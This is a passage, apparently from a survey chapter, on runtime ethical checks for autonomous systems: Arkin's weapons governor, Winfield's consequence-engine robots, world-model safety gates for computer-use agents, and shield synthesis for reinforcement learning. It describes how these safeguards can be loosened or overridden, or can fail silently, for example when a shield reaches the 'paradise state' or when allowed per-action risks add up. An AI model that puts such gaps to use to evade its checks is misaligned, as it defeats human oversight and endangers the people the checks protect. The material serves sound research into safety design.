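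Matthias expanded on this in an interview with Reisener and Lehr (2012), *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden*. Military officials write the rules of engagement in secret, he said, and nobody outside can hold them to account. Impartial rules would sometimes favour the enemy, so an army has a reason to install an interpretation that favours its own side. Neither the public nor the enemy can read the code, though the enemy has an obvious interest in what it does. He wanted independent third parties to design these modules.

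Armies have some reasons of their own to want restraint, and Arkin mentions the effect of the My Lai massacre on American public opinion and troop morale. Still, an army can loosen the governor's check without changing the laws of war. It can lower a certainty threshold, raise the military necessity assigned to a target or rewrite the table of acceptable harm. The design in Arkin, Wagner and Duncan's *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* also lets a human operator override a prohibition after explicitly accepting responsibility.

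Matthias also gave an example of contradictory rules from the Kosovo rules of engagement, which Arkin quotes in his book. One rule protects civilians and civilian objects. Another makes an enemy aircraft a legitimate target when it flies over enemy territory, and Matthias pointed out that, read literally, this covers airliners. If both rules are coded, the governor can resolve the contradiction, because a prohibition always overrides an obligation to attack. The larger problem is labelling, since the prohibition protects an airliner only if the robot recognises it as an airliner and not just as an enemy aircraft.

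He also objects that a governor treats morality as a feedback loop, in which a device corrects deviations from some reference action. That description fits a different part of Arkin's design, not the governor itself. This part is a number called "guilt" that rises each time the robot appears to have broken a rule. When it reaches a limit, the robot can no longer fire. Sharkey compared this to a thermostat and suggested "weapons disabler" as a more honest name. He worried that words like "guilt" and "compassion" would persuade lawmakers that the software does more than it does.

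Matthias also argued that the governor leaves out conscience and dissent, and the design does little to address this objection. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan say that a robot should refuse an unlawful order. A governor could do that, but only on the basis of the rules it already holds, whereas a soldier can decide that the rules themselves are wrong.

### Arkin's comparison with real soldiers

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin argues that robots should be compared with soldiers as they actually behave, and he doesn't claim that a robot would behave perfectly. He draws on a 2006 report by the US Army's Surgeon General about troops in Iraq. About 10% of soldiers and marines reported mistreating noncombatants, which meant damaging property or hitting or kicking someone when it wasn't necessary. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines thought that noncombatants deserved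 dignity and respect, and 17% of the troops would have treated all noncombatants as insurgents. Just over half of the soldiers (55%) and fewer than half of the marines (40%) said they would report a comrade for hurting or killing an innocent noncombatant.

These figures are good evidence that training does not make soldiers reliably follow the law, but weaker evidence for using robots instead. The survey recorded attitudes and admitted misconduct, so it did not measure how often soldiers mistake a civilian for a fighter, which a builder would need to know to compare them with a robot. Much of the misconduct, such as kicking someone, was also outside what a governor for lethal force would check. Sharkey replied that human failings do not show that a machine would do better, and he would rather spend the money on training soldiers and holding them accountable.

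Arkin gives reasons why a machine might do better. It would not act out of anger or fear, and the survey found that angry troops were about twice as likely to mistreat people. It could combine information from many sensors quickly. It also need not have the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already expect, known as "scenario fulfilment". Researchers think this contributed to the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

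His best argument is that a robot need not protect itself. A soldier facing an unclear threat has a strong reason to shoot first, because waiting to be sure may be fatal. A robot can wait, move closer or let someone destroy it. In the village example, this would make a threshold of 0.99 acceptable, because each false alarm risks a machine instead of a life. The argument doesn't depend on any great advance in artificial intelligence.

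Arkin's argument relies on robots being able to wait before firing, and whether they can depends on how armies choose to use them. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan concede that nobody can guarantee that an army will build a robot to prioritise civilian lives over its own existence. They also want robots to be able to defend soldiers under attack, and those soldiers can die if the robot holds fire. Matthias described a combat robot that detects a muzzle flash and immediately fires back at the same spot. A robot built for that purpose does not wait, so Arkin's argument does not apply to it.

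Asaro accepts that better machines would be valuable, but argues that if software could recognise civilians better than people do, it could advise the person who decides whether to fire. Remote control already takes soldiers out of danger without automating that decision. Arkin replies that war is becoming too fast for a person to make each decision and that an enemy may cut the communication link. He also notes that drones have been misused with a human operator in charge. Asaro himself warns that a badly trained person who has seconds to approve each target on a screen may be no better than an automaton.

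### Whether a machine should decide at all

Asaro would object even to a robot that could tell fighters from civilians better than any soldier and whose verdicts on proportionality satisfied every military lawyer. He thinks that the law imposes a duty to consider the lives at stake before taking them, and that a calculation does not fulfil that duty even if its result is right. In his view, a person has to make an informed decision each time.

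Human Rights Watch argues similarly that a machine cannot understand the value of a human life and that its algorithms reduce people to data points. Sparrow, in *Robots and respect*, explores the idea that killing by machine fails to respect the humanity of the enemy. He notes that the argument is strongest if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is only a commander's weapon, it is less clear why using it is more disrespectful than using a missile.

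Better accuracy cannot answer this objection, because the people who hold it are not predicting errors. They also cannot prove it. ICRAC, the campaign group that Asaro, Sharkey, Sparrow and Jürgen Altmann founded in 2009, acknowledges in *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict* that it declared a new principle and never claimed that law, philosophy or science could prove it. Someone who thinks only outcomes matter will probably reject the principle, and test results are unlikely to settle the disagreement.

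However, this objection applies mainly to the part of the robot that proposes the strike, and much less to the governor, which can only stop a strike. If a governor were fitted to a drone that a person controls, it would act as a second check on a human decision, which Asaro's principle would allow.

### Policy in late 2026

No treaty in force deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to the treaty's review conference in 2026. The group works by consensus, so one country can block an agreement that most others want. The UN General Assembly can act by majority, but its resolutions do not bind states. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3 for further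 consultations.

The United States does not ban these weapons either. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. This is looser than Asaro's principle because it does not require a person to approve each strike. Once someone has activated a weapon, it may select and attack targets by itself, provided it has passed testing and, in many cases, a review by senior officials.

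## Predicting outcomes before acting: Winfield's consequence-engine robots

Arkin's governor can always fall back on holding fire, but a robot that sees someone about to walk into a hole has no such fallback, because the person will fall if the robot stands still. Winfield's consequence engine therefore simulates and scores standing still like any other action.

Winfield used to think that a robot could not choose its actions on ethical grounds. Winfield (2025), in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, explains that he changed his mind partly because the main component, a simulator, already existed. Roboticists routinely test a control program in a simulator before they run it on a real robot. He proposed running the simulator while the robot is working, so that the robot could test each action just before taking it.

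### One cycle of the engine

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, run the engine alongside the robot's ordinary controller, which would also work without it. Each cycle has four steps:

1. A tracking system finds the robot and everyone near it, and the engine copies their positions and headings into the simulator.
2. For each action the robot could take next, the engine simulates the robot carrying it out while the others continue on their way.
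3. An evaluator scores how dangerous the outcome is for the robot and for each person.
4. A fixed rule compares the scores and tells the controller which actions to prefer.

The engine then starts again from fresh data. In the 2014 robots, a cycle took half a second and the simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so each cycle could simulate 300 seconds of events. Winfield and colleagues looked 10 seconds ahead, which let the engine test about 30 actions per cycle. Either looking 20 seconds ahead or using a more detailed simulator that ran at half the speed would have cut that to 15.

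### The hole in the floor

Winfield and colleagues illustrate the rule with a robot and a human who are both heading for a hole. The robot has four possible actions, and the scores run from 0 (safe) to 10 (very dangerous):

| Robot's action | Robot's score | Human's score | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Robot is safe, human falls in |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
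| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot and human collide at low speed |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot is safe, human falls in |

The rule first checks whether the human is equally safe whatever the robot does. If so, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. If not, it takes the action with the lowest score for the human. Here the human's scores are 10, 10, 4 and 10, so the robot goes ahead right, the action that scores 4. It deliberately bumps into the human, at some risk to both, because every other action ends with the human in the hole.

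Ahead right also has the lowest total, 8, so a robot that added the two scores would make the same choice. The two methods would give different results if the robot could stop the human only by falling into the hole itself, for scores of 10 and 4. The published rule would send the robot into the hole, but the adding robot would let the human fall, because going in totals 14 and standing still totals 10.

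### Trials with one, two and three robots

Winfield and colleagues ran the real trials with e-pucks, small wheeled robots, in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres. The hole was a virtual square, 60 centimetres across. An overhead camera system tracked the robots and a laptop ran the simulations, so the rescuing robot did not have to detect the hole or anyone's position with its own sensors.

Other e-pucks stood in for humans. They drove straight ahead and could not detect the hole, but they avoided obstacles, so the rescuer could save one by getting in its way and making it swerve.

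The program scored a grid of 30 points that the rescuer could drive to, rather than applying the if-then rule literally. One part of the score favoured points near the rescuer's own goal. A stronger part, which applied only when the simulation predicted danger to a stand-in, favoured points near that stand-in.

In the first trial the rescuer was alone, and the direct route to its goal led into the hole. It drove round the hole every time. The second trial added one stand-in, and the rescuer left its route, headed off the stand-in and then went on to its goal. This worked in every run, although Winfield and colleagues do not say how many there were.

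In the third trial, two stand-ins headed for the hole from the same distance. Winfield (2014) reports the results of the trial's 33 runs in a blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*. The rescuer saved one stand-in in 16 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14. Overall, it saved 22 of the 66 stand-ins, even though it usually had time to reach at least one.

### Why the rescuer switched between the two

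When Winfield studied the videos of the failed runs, he saw a behaviour he calls dithering, in which the rescuer started towards one stand-in, turned towards the other almost at once, and lost so much time that it reached neither.

The robot can switch back and forth between two people in equal danger because the engine keeps no record of its previous choice. It scores all the actions again every half second, and a tiny change in position can change which person it chooses. Each choice looks sound by itself because the engine simulates only that choice. When it tests driving to the left-hand stand-in, for example, it simulates the robot going all the way there, so it predicts a rescue. But the robot follows that plan for only half a second before the engine chooses again, and the simulation leaves out those later choices.

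Suppose two stand-ins are in opposite directions, each three seconds from the rescuer, and both will fall in five seconds. If the rescuer reverses every half second, after two seconds it is back where it started with three seconds left. With a perfect simulation it could still save one, because half a second later only one rescue would be possible and the scores would no longer be equal. But a real robot takes time to turn and its predictions are slightly off, and the switching has used up the two spare seconds that would have made up for this.

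Chance explains much of the rescuer's success. The robots never started at exactly the same places or times, so the engine sometimes detected danger to one stand-in first, and the rescuer got far enough towards it to save it. In three runs the rescuer was quick enough to save the other as well.

Making the engine choose less often won't fix this by itself, because the stand-ins do not drive in perfectly straight lines and the frequent restarts correct the simulation as the rescuer gets closer. Winfield and colleagues credit these restarts for the reliable rescues in the second trial. In *Ethics for Autonomous Robots* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2015), they also reject making the robot stick to its first decision, which they call "just as bad". A robot that never reconsidered might chase someone who had already stopped, or whom it could no longer reach. An obvious compromise is to let the robot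 change course only when the new option is better by some margin.

Winfield and colleagues deliberately wrote no rule for choosing between the stand-ins because they thought ethicists should decide such a rule. That is a good reason for an engineer not to decide whose life comes first, but a weaker reason to let the robot keep switching between stand-ins, since it could choose one at random and keep to its choice without favouring anyone. If such a robot reached its chosen stand-in as reliably as the rescuer did in the second trial, it would have saved at least 33 of the 66. A reader of Winfield's blog pointed out that in Asimov's novel *The Robots of Dawn*, a robot that faces two equal harms picks one at random and does not hesitate further.

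### Humanoid robots with Asimov's priorities

In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) moved the engine to small humanoid NAO robots and gave it all three of Asimov's laws. One NAO ran the engine and another stood in for the human. The arena contained two small tables, A and B, and the experimenters could make either dangerous.

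About once a second, the engine worked out which table the stand-in was heading for from the direction of its gaze. It then simulated up to five destinations for the robot: the two tables and three points on the stand-in's predicted path. It scored safety by the final distance d from the dangerous table:

safety = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−10(d − 0.25)</sup>)

With d in metres, this gives 0.08 at the table, 0.5 at 25 centimetres and 0.92 at 50 centimetres. If the stand-in's predicted safety was 0.75 or less, meaning it would end up within about 36 centimetres of the danger, the engine ignored everything else. Above that level, the engine considered the robot's own safety and whether it was obeying an order, and obeying the order outweighed the robot's safety.

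Vanderelst and Winfield ran the same program in four situations, with five trials of each:

| Experiment | Situation | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | The robot's goal is the dangerous table, and the stand-in stays where it is | Went to the safe table instead |
| Obedience | The same, but the stand-in orders the robot to the dangerous table | Went to the dangerous table |
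| Human safety | The stand-in walks towards the dangerous table, and the robot's goal is the other one | Blocked the stand-in, then went to its goal |
| Human safety and obedience | The same, but the stand-in has ordered the robot to the other table | Blocked the stand-in first, then obeyed |

An earlier version of the paper, Vanderelst and Winfield's *An architecture for ethical robots* (2016), includes a control for the last experiment. It shows that the robot disobeyed only when it had someone to protect. When the stand-in was walking towards a safe table, the robot left it alone and obeyed an order to go to the dangerous table.

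These trials confirm that the robot followed the intended priorities, but the conditions were favourable. The robot could walk more than twice as fast as the stand-in, and the stand-in turned its head towards its destination. The obedience result also means that anyone who can speak a recognised command can send the robot into danger. Winfield (2018) notes in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* that such a robot is also surprisingly easy to make competitive or aggressive.

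Winfield also reports that when the same humanoid faced two endangered stand-ins, it set off towards one and then switched to the other in three of five trials. The 2017 program already guarded against needless switching by enforcing an action only if it scored at least 0.2 more than the next best. But this margin compares the options at a single moment and gives no extra weight to what the robot is already doing.

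The humanoid also tended to favour the slower of the two stand-ins. The program had no rule for whom to save, so the way it selected actions produced a preference that nobody had chosen.

### Proving properties of the engine

A few dozen trials can't show how a robot will behave in situations they didn't include. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, therefore rebuilt the consequence engine as a program they could model-check. A model checker tests whether a stated property holds in every possible run of a program.

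This only works if the number of possible situations is finite, so they replaced the arena with a five-by-five grid with the hole in the middle. The robot and two humans start along one side. At each step the robot can move in a straight line to any square, and each human has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The engine keeps the actions that do the least harm to the humans, then, among those, the ones that do the least harm to the robot. The robot takes whichever remaining action brings it closest to its goal.

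| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| The robot always reaches its goal | Proved |
| No human ever falls into the hole | Not true in every run |
| If the robot registers that a human is in danger and has a safe path to that human, the human never falls in | Proved for each human |
| The engine selects an action that puts a human in the hole only if every other action would too | Proved for the engine by itself |

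The second property fails because the hole sometimes lies between the robot and a human, and the robot would fall in before reaching them. More surprisingly, the third property holds for both humans, but only because the hole happened to block the way to human 2 whenever both were in danger. If the robot could have reached either one, it would have had to leave the other, and the property would not have held for both. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that this is an accident of the layout. A builder who read only the proved statement could easily mistake it for a guarantee that the robot can handle two emergencies at once.

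The proof had shown only that a human could fall. Dennis and colleagues then exported the program to PRISM, a tool that calculates how likely each outcome is, and found that human 1 never falls but human 2 falls with a probability of 0.71875.

The cause is the robot's first move. The engine registers danger only when a human is next to the hole, and at the start neither human is. It therefore rates all the robot's moves as equally safe for the humans, and the robot heads for the far corner, the safe square closest to its goal. By the time human 2 is in danger, the hole is in the robot's way. An engine that predicted one more step ahead could have detected the problem before the robot moved.

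For the last property, Dennis and colleagues removed the grid. They gave the engine four abstract actions and let the model checker attach any combination of four outcomes to each: a human falling in, the robot falling in, a human colliding and the robot colliding. That makes 65,536 cases. They proved that the engine follows its priorities in all of them, so it ranks actions correctly whatever the simulator predicts. The accuracy of those predictions is a separate matter, as the accuracy of the evidence was for Arkin's governor.

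The proofs apply to the rebuilt program, which worked differently from the one that drove the e-pucks. The grid also could not have reproduced the worst failure of the real trials, in which the robot got caught between two people. On the grid, a robot reaches any square in a single step, so it cannot turn back halfway.

### Where the predictions and scores fall short

Even the physical robots used a very simple model of other people, which assumed that a person would keep moving in a straight line at the same speed unless something got in the way. In Winfield's pedestrian experiment, two robots with consequence engines approached each other, and each assumed that the other would go straight on. They passed without trouble in four of five runs. In the fifth, each robot's prediction was wrong because the other was making predictions too, and both turned the same way and briefly blocked each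 other.

The 2014 engine also had a fixed map, so it could not account for a second hole that appeared during a run. It could only choose where to drive, whereas a person who saw someone approaching a hole would probably shout before running to block the way. Winfield later had the robot call out "danger!" If the stand-in replies that it has understood, the robot stops treating it as unaware of the hole and doesn't intervene. This avoids physically blocking someone who knows the risk and has decided to take it.

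The engine that Dennis and colleagues built scores harm with a single number and adds up the scores for all the humans. With the scores from the hole example, three people bumped at low speed would count as 12 and one person in the hole as 10, so the engine would let that person fall. A builder can change the scores, but with any fixed scores, enough small harms will outweigh a large one.

The strict order of priorities has the opposite fault, because it allows no trade-off between the robot's safety and a human's. As Dennis and colleagues point out, the engine cannot let a robot save itself from destruction by moving slightly too close to a person. The engine also assigns an outcome the same severity in every context. They think this is too simple for a home, where a robot may have to weigh someone's privacy against the need to report a problem.

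Vanderelst and Winfield set two conditions for using such an engine outside the laboratory. Someone must be able to judge how good an action is from its predicted outcome, and the robot must be able to predict that outcome well enough. They argue that a robot that reminds a patient to take medicine could meet both conditions, with a health worker or a database supplying the expected benefit and harm. That is plausible, but the predictions would then come from the health worker or database, and the robot would only compare a number with a threshold.

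In *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (Robohub, 2015), Winfield quotes the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, who gave a limited yes when asked whether the robot was ethical at all. She wrote that most moral theories give some weight to consequences, so the robot can take one kind of moral consideration into account. That doesn't mean it can choose the right action all things considered.

### Learned simulators

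Winfield wrote in 2025 that no ethical robots were in real-world use. His method has spread further than the robots because engineers can now train a simulator instead of writing one. The trained simulator, called a world model, learns from recorded experience to predict what will follow an action. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of world models for agents built on language models, describes a "safety gate" that simulates an action and lets the agent take it only if the predicted outcome is good.

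In *SafePred*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) built such a check for agents that operate a computer. In one example, an agent setting up a project changes the computer's main version of Python, a programming language. This fixes the immediate problem but breaks other software that depends on the old version. SafePred uses a language model to predict both the next screen and the longer-term effect of an action, compares these predictions with written safety policies, and makes the agent reconsider if the risk is too high.

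On OS-Harm, a set of safety tests for such agents, the agent complied with the policies in 99% of tasks with SafePred, compared with 87% with no check and 93% with HarmonyGuard, an earlier system that judges only the current action. The agent completed 35% of tasks with SafePred, compared with 22% with no check and 24% with HarmonyGuard. SafePred also advises the agent on how to replan, so not all of this improvement comes from prediction.

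Prediction should help most with delayed harms, but there is little evidence that it does. The percentages imply that 44 of the tasks carried long-term risks. The agent complied in 41 of these with no check, and in all 44 with either SafePred or a general safety instruction, though with the instruction it completed only one task. Chen and colleagues report a 35% completion rate for SafePred on these tasks, but their other figures imply 11 of 44 (25%), compared with 10 of 44 with no check.

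The check depends heavily on the quality of the world model. When Chen and colleagues used smaller models without extra training, the models often flagged reasonable exploration as risky, which held the agent back. Predicting several steps ahead is also still difficult. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports that training raised a model's accuracy in predicting how a computer would respond to a command from 69.9% to 78.3%. If errors at each step were independent, the trained model would get five steps in a row right only about 29% of the time. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by asking for a general description of the long-term effect instead of simulating each step.

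Another problem is that a world model learned from camera images may leave out what makes a situation dangerous. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) tested a robot that had to lift a pan of wax off a hotplate before it overheated. An ordinary camera does not measure temperature, so a safety check that relies on one can act at the wrong time. More camera data would not necessarily help. According to *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026), a world model can do well at the prediction task it was trained on while discarding information that the safety check needs.

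Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, make the check more cautious when the world model turns out to be wrong. Their system compares each prediction with what the robot then observes. If the gap grows, it considers a wider range of outcomes and judges the next action by the worst of them. They trained a simulated car on ordinary ground and then added a slippery patch where it moved 1.5 times as fast. Cars with earlier safety checks hit an obstacle, while theirs steered away in time. Winfield's engine could have made the same comparison every half second, but it discarded its old predictions. The method catches only errors that show up in the observations before the harm occurs. With the wax, the camera image could match the prediction while the temperature kept rising.

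## Computing a shield that comes with a proof

Winfield's engine looks ten seconds ahead and repeats this every half second, whereas shield synthesis does all its looking ahead before the agent starts. A program checks every situation in a simplified model of the world and finds those from which the agent can always avoid breaking the norm, whatever happens next. While the agent is running, the shield only looks up the result. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff. Reacting at the edge is too late, so the shield has to rule out every combination of speed and position from which the car can no longer stop in time.

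### Stating the norm in temporal logic

Temporal logic adds operators about time to "and", "or" and "not". In the version that Alshiekh and colleagues use, G means that something holds at every step, X means that it holds at the next step, and F means that it holds eventually.

Their running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. An agent opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to save energy, without knowing how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. The tank must never run dry or overflow. To limit wear, the valve must also stay in each position for at least three seconds. With one step per second, the specification has four parts:

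| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G(level > 0) | The tank never runs dry |
| G(level < 100) | The tank never overflows |
| G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)) | Once the valve closes, it stays closed for two more seconds |
| G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open)) | Once the valve opens, it stays open for two more seconds |

A shield of this kind enforces only "safety" specifications, where every violation, such as an overflow, happens at a definite moment and can't be undone. "The robot eventually delivers the medicine" is not a safety specification, because the robot might still deliver it, however late it is. "The robot delivers the medicine within ten minutes" is a safety specification. A builder can therefore write a prohibition directly but has to give a duty a time limit. Norms with exceptions need other logics, which the next section covers.

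### Turning the norm into a game

The abstraction describes what the tank can do. When the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second, and when it is closed, no water flows in. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second. The abstraction contains no probabilities and nothing about the heater. It may allow things the real tank never does, but it must include everything the real tank can do.

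The synthesis program combines the specification and the abstraction into a two-player game. One player, the environment, picks any inflow and outflow within the limits. The other picks the valve's position and loses if the specification is ever broken. For the tank, the game has 602 states, which combine the water level with the valve's recent history and include a single error state for all violations.

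The program then looks for the winning region, the set of states from which the agent can avoid ever losing. It starts with all the states that don't yet break the specification. It discards any state in which every available action might lead outside the set, and repeats this until no more states can be discarded.

In whole litres, the upper limit for the tank comes out like this:

1. The level must never exceed 99.
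2. If the valve has to stay open for one more second, up to 2 litres may still come in, so the level must be at most 97.
3. If it has to stay open for two more seconds, the level must be at most 95.
4. Opening the valve starts a three-second commitment, so the level must be at most 93 beforehand.

The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. A valve that has already been open for three seconds may stay open up to 97 litres, because the agent can then close it a second later.

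The lower limit follows in the same way. Closing the valve commits the agent to three seconds without inflow, during which up to 3 litres may drain. The level must still be at least 1 litre at the end, so the shield forbids closing the valve when the level is below 4 litres. If the inflow and outflow are then both 1 litre a second, the level never rises and the shield keeps the valve open indefinitely.

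### How the two kinds of shield affect learning

Once the program has the winning region, it can build a "preemptive" shield, which removes any option that might lead outside the region, or a "post-posed" (correcting) shield, which overrides such a choice after the agent has made it.

A preemptive shield reduces the set of actions the learner can choose from. A learning algorithm that is guaranteed to find the best policy in an ordinary problem will therefore find the best safe policy here. The learner must observe the shield's state as well as the tank's, because the permitted actions depend on how long the valve has been open. The algorithm must also accept a set of actions that changes at every step. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that only some algorithms can do this, whereas a correcting shield works with any algorithm.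 A correcting shield even works with an agent that no longer learns.

But suppose that during training the tank holds 97 litres, the agent proposes to open the valve, and a correcting shield keeps it closed. What should the agent learn about opening the valve?

One option is to give the rejected proposal the reward earned by the action the shield carried out instead. The agent then rates opening and staying closed as equally good, and may keep proposing to open the valve at 97 litres indefinitely. This is harmless while the shield is on, but the tank can overflow if someone removes it. The other option is to punish each rejected proposal. The agent then learns to avoid the ones it has tried, but Alshiekh and colleagues warn that unsafe actions may remain in its final policy. With either option, the shield has to stay on after training. A preemptive shield has to stay on too, because the agent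 has never learned what the removed actions do.

Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield takes the first safe one. With such a list, the hospital robot from the first section would have gone round by the corridor instead of handing its box to the porter. The agent can also use the list to learn about several actions in one step.

### What the proof guarantees

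Alshiekh and colleagues prove two properties of their shields. The first is correctness, which means that as long as the world behaves as the abstraction allows, the agent never breaks the specification and the shield always leaves it at least one action. This follows from how the shield is built, since the agent starts in the winning region and every permitted action keeps it there.

The second property is minimum interference. The shield blocks an action only if, in some possible world consistent with the abstraction and all observations so far, the action would create a risk that no later choice could remove.

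"Minimum" here is relative to the abstraction. If the real inflow never exceeded 1.5 litres a second, opening the valve at 94 litres would bring the level to 98.5 at most, but the shield would still forbid it because the abstraction allows an inflow of 2. A cautious model therefore leaves the agent less freedom, even with a proof of minimum interference.

Neither proof holds any longer if something happens that the abstraction rules out. The game counts such a case as a win for the agent, since nobody can plan for behaviour that the model excludes. The construction sends all these cases to a "paradise state", in which every action counts as safe. Suppose a faulty pump raises the inflow to 3 litres a second and the agent opens the valve when the tank holds 93 litres. After one second the tank holds 96 litres, more than the abstraction allows, and from then on the shield blocks nothing. A builder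 would do well to connect the paradise state to an alarm or an emergency stop, because reaching it proves that the model is wrong.

### The first experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields on five tasks:

| Task | What the shield had to prevent | Time to compute the shield | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on a 9×9 grid | Hitting a wall, or staying on a bomb for more than two steps | 2 seconds | Shielded agent learned faster and had no violations |
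| Robot on a 15×9 grid | Hitting a wall or a moving opponent | 0.6 seconds | No violations with a shield |
| Car driving round a block | Hitting a wall | 2 seconds | Never crashed with a shield, still crashed at the end of training without one |
| *Seaquest*, a submarine video game | Running out of oxygen, or surfacing too early without any divers | Not reported | Same score with and without a shield, no violations with one |
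| Water tank | Breaking any of the four rules | Under 1 second | Both agents found the best policy, the shielded one much sooner |

Large penalties for unsafe actions worked less well than the shield. On the 9×9 grid, an unshielded agent given these penalties never reached the highest reward, but the shielded agent did. On the 15×9 grid, penalties hindered even shielded agents. The only agent to find the best route submitted a ranked list of three actions and was not penalized for those the shield rejected.

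In these tests the shields had nearly ideal information. The abstractions of the two grids were exact. In *Seaquest* the agent received only the screen image, but the shield read the depth, oxygen level and number of divers directly from the simulator. The results are good evidence that the method works when the model and the labels are right, but they don't show how hard it is to get them right.

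### When some risk is unavoidable

The shield for the water tank treats an outcome with a probability of one in a million exactly like a certain one. On a slippery floor, where almost any step might end in a fall, such a shield could forbid nearly everything. Later designs therefore calculate how risky each action is. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020), in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, credit Jansen and colleagues with the first shields of this kind, which compare each action with the safest one available:

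allow the action if δ × (risk of the action) ≤ (risk of the safest action)

If δ is 0.5 and the safest action carries a 2% risk, the shield allows any action with a risk of up to 4%. If the safest action carries no risk, the shield allows only risk-free actions, as in the original design.

Pranger and Könighofer use a fixed limit on risk instead. If every action exceeds it, their shield allows the least risky one. They tested it on a grid where the agent had a 10% chance of slipping on certain tiles next to lava. With limits of 1% and 0.1%, the agent learned quickly and seldom fell in. Without a shield, it also learned to collect a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training.

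Small risks add up, though. Suppose the limit is 5% and a robot passes 20 junctions a day, each with a safe route and a shortcut that has a 5% chance of an accident. The shield allows every shortcut, and a robot that takes them all has a 64% chance of an accident that day (1 − 0.95²⁰). The risk calculation assumes that the robot will act as safely as possible after the present choice, but nothing makes it do so. Pranger and Könighofer write that their shield provably enforces the chosen limit, which is true of each action but true of a whole day only if the limit is zero.

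*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no design can fully solve this problem. The argument can be illustrated with a lift that takes a robot to floor 1 or floor 2 with equal probability. On each floor the robot can make a careful move or a reckless one that is certain to cause an accident, and the specification allows a 50% chance of an accident overall. A robot that is reckless on either floor alone meets the specification, but one that is reckless on both always has an accident.

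When the robot reaches floor 1 and proposes the reckless move, the shield has no information about what it would have done on floor 2. Allowing reckless moves on both floors lets through the robot that always has an accident, while blocking them on either floor interferes with a robot that was within the limit. For any limit strictly between 0 and 100%, there are cases like this in which a shield cannot both guarantee safety and leave every safe agent alone. The two properties that Alshiekh and colleagues proved together are therefore compatible in general only when the specification allows no risk.

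Heck and colleagues keep the guarantee and accept some interference. Their shield starts out allowing only the safest actions. After each run, it checks the choices it blocked and permits them in future if even the most dangerous agent it would then allow stays within the overall limit. It must not do this during a run, because that can let unsafe agents through.

In one of their drone-delivery tests, the limit was a 20% chance of a crash. The results show what the guarantee costs:

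| Shield | Chance of a crash | Share of the agent's choices allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | All |
| Only the safest actions | 0% | 21% |
| Fixed margin over the safest action | 24% | All |
| Extended after each run | 16% | 54% |

The shield with a fixed margin blocked nothing, so it exceeded the limit. The shield that Heck and colleagues extended after each run stayed within the limit and allowed more than twice as many choices as the strictest shield.

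### Computing the shield while the agent is moving

Analysing every action in every state in advance takes a lot of time and memory, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features in the model. Many of the states may never occur. Könighofer and colleagues therefore compute the shield while the agent is running, without ever building the complete model. For example, a service robot that enters a corridor has nothing to decide until it reaches the other end. In the meantime, the program works out where the other robots might be by then and how risky each of the next options would be.

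The drawback is that the program looks only a limited number of steps ahead. If the one-way door in the hospital corridor lies beyond that horizon, the shield will let the robot walk into the trap, whereas a shield computed from a complete model would stop it.

*Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) applies a similar idea to groups of robots. One shield for the whole group soon becomes too large to compute. If each shield covers a separate area instead, robots get stuck at the borders, because neither shield has information about the other side. Xiao and colleagues give each robot its own shield, which checks a few steps ahead. The shields merge when robots come close to each other and split again when they move apart. If all the robots gather in one place, the system again has a single large shield.

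### Shields without a given model

Every method so far requires someone to supply a model. In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) describe a program that learns one during training. It records what the agent does and what follows, and treats two situations as the same if they have led to the same results over a long enough sequence of steps. It regularly computes a new shield from this model. If the agent has hit a wall in one situation, the shield can then also protect it in others that the program treats as the same.

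Waga and colleagues count untried actions as safe, because otherwise the agent could hardly explore. The agent therefore has to make some mistakes before the shield can prevent similar ones. The proof of safety applies only once the learned model covers everything the real system can do.

Waga and colleagues compared agents with and without this shield on seven tasks, with 30 training runs for each. The shield reduced the number of training episodes with violations on every task, but by very different amounts. In a car-racing game the number fell by about 77%, from an average of 180. On a small grid with a second robot that moved at random, it fell by only about a fifth, from 6,996 to 5,623. That reduction is useful in a simulator, but thousands of violations would be unacceptable in a hospital. Agents trained with the shield on that grid also completed slightly fewer test episodes without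 a violation, 73% compared with 80% for agents trained without it. The researchers suspect that the shield had blocked some useful exploration.

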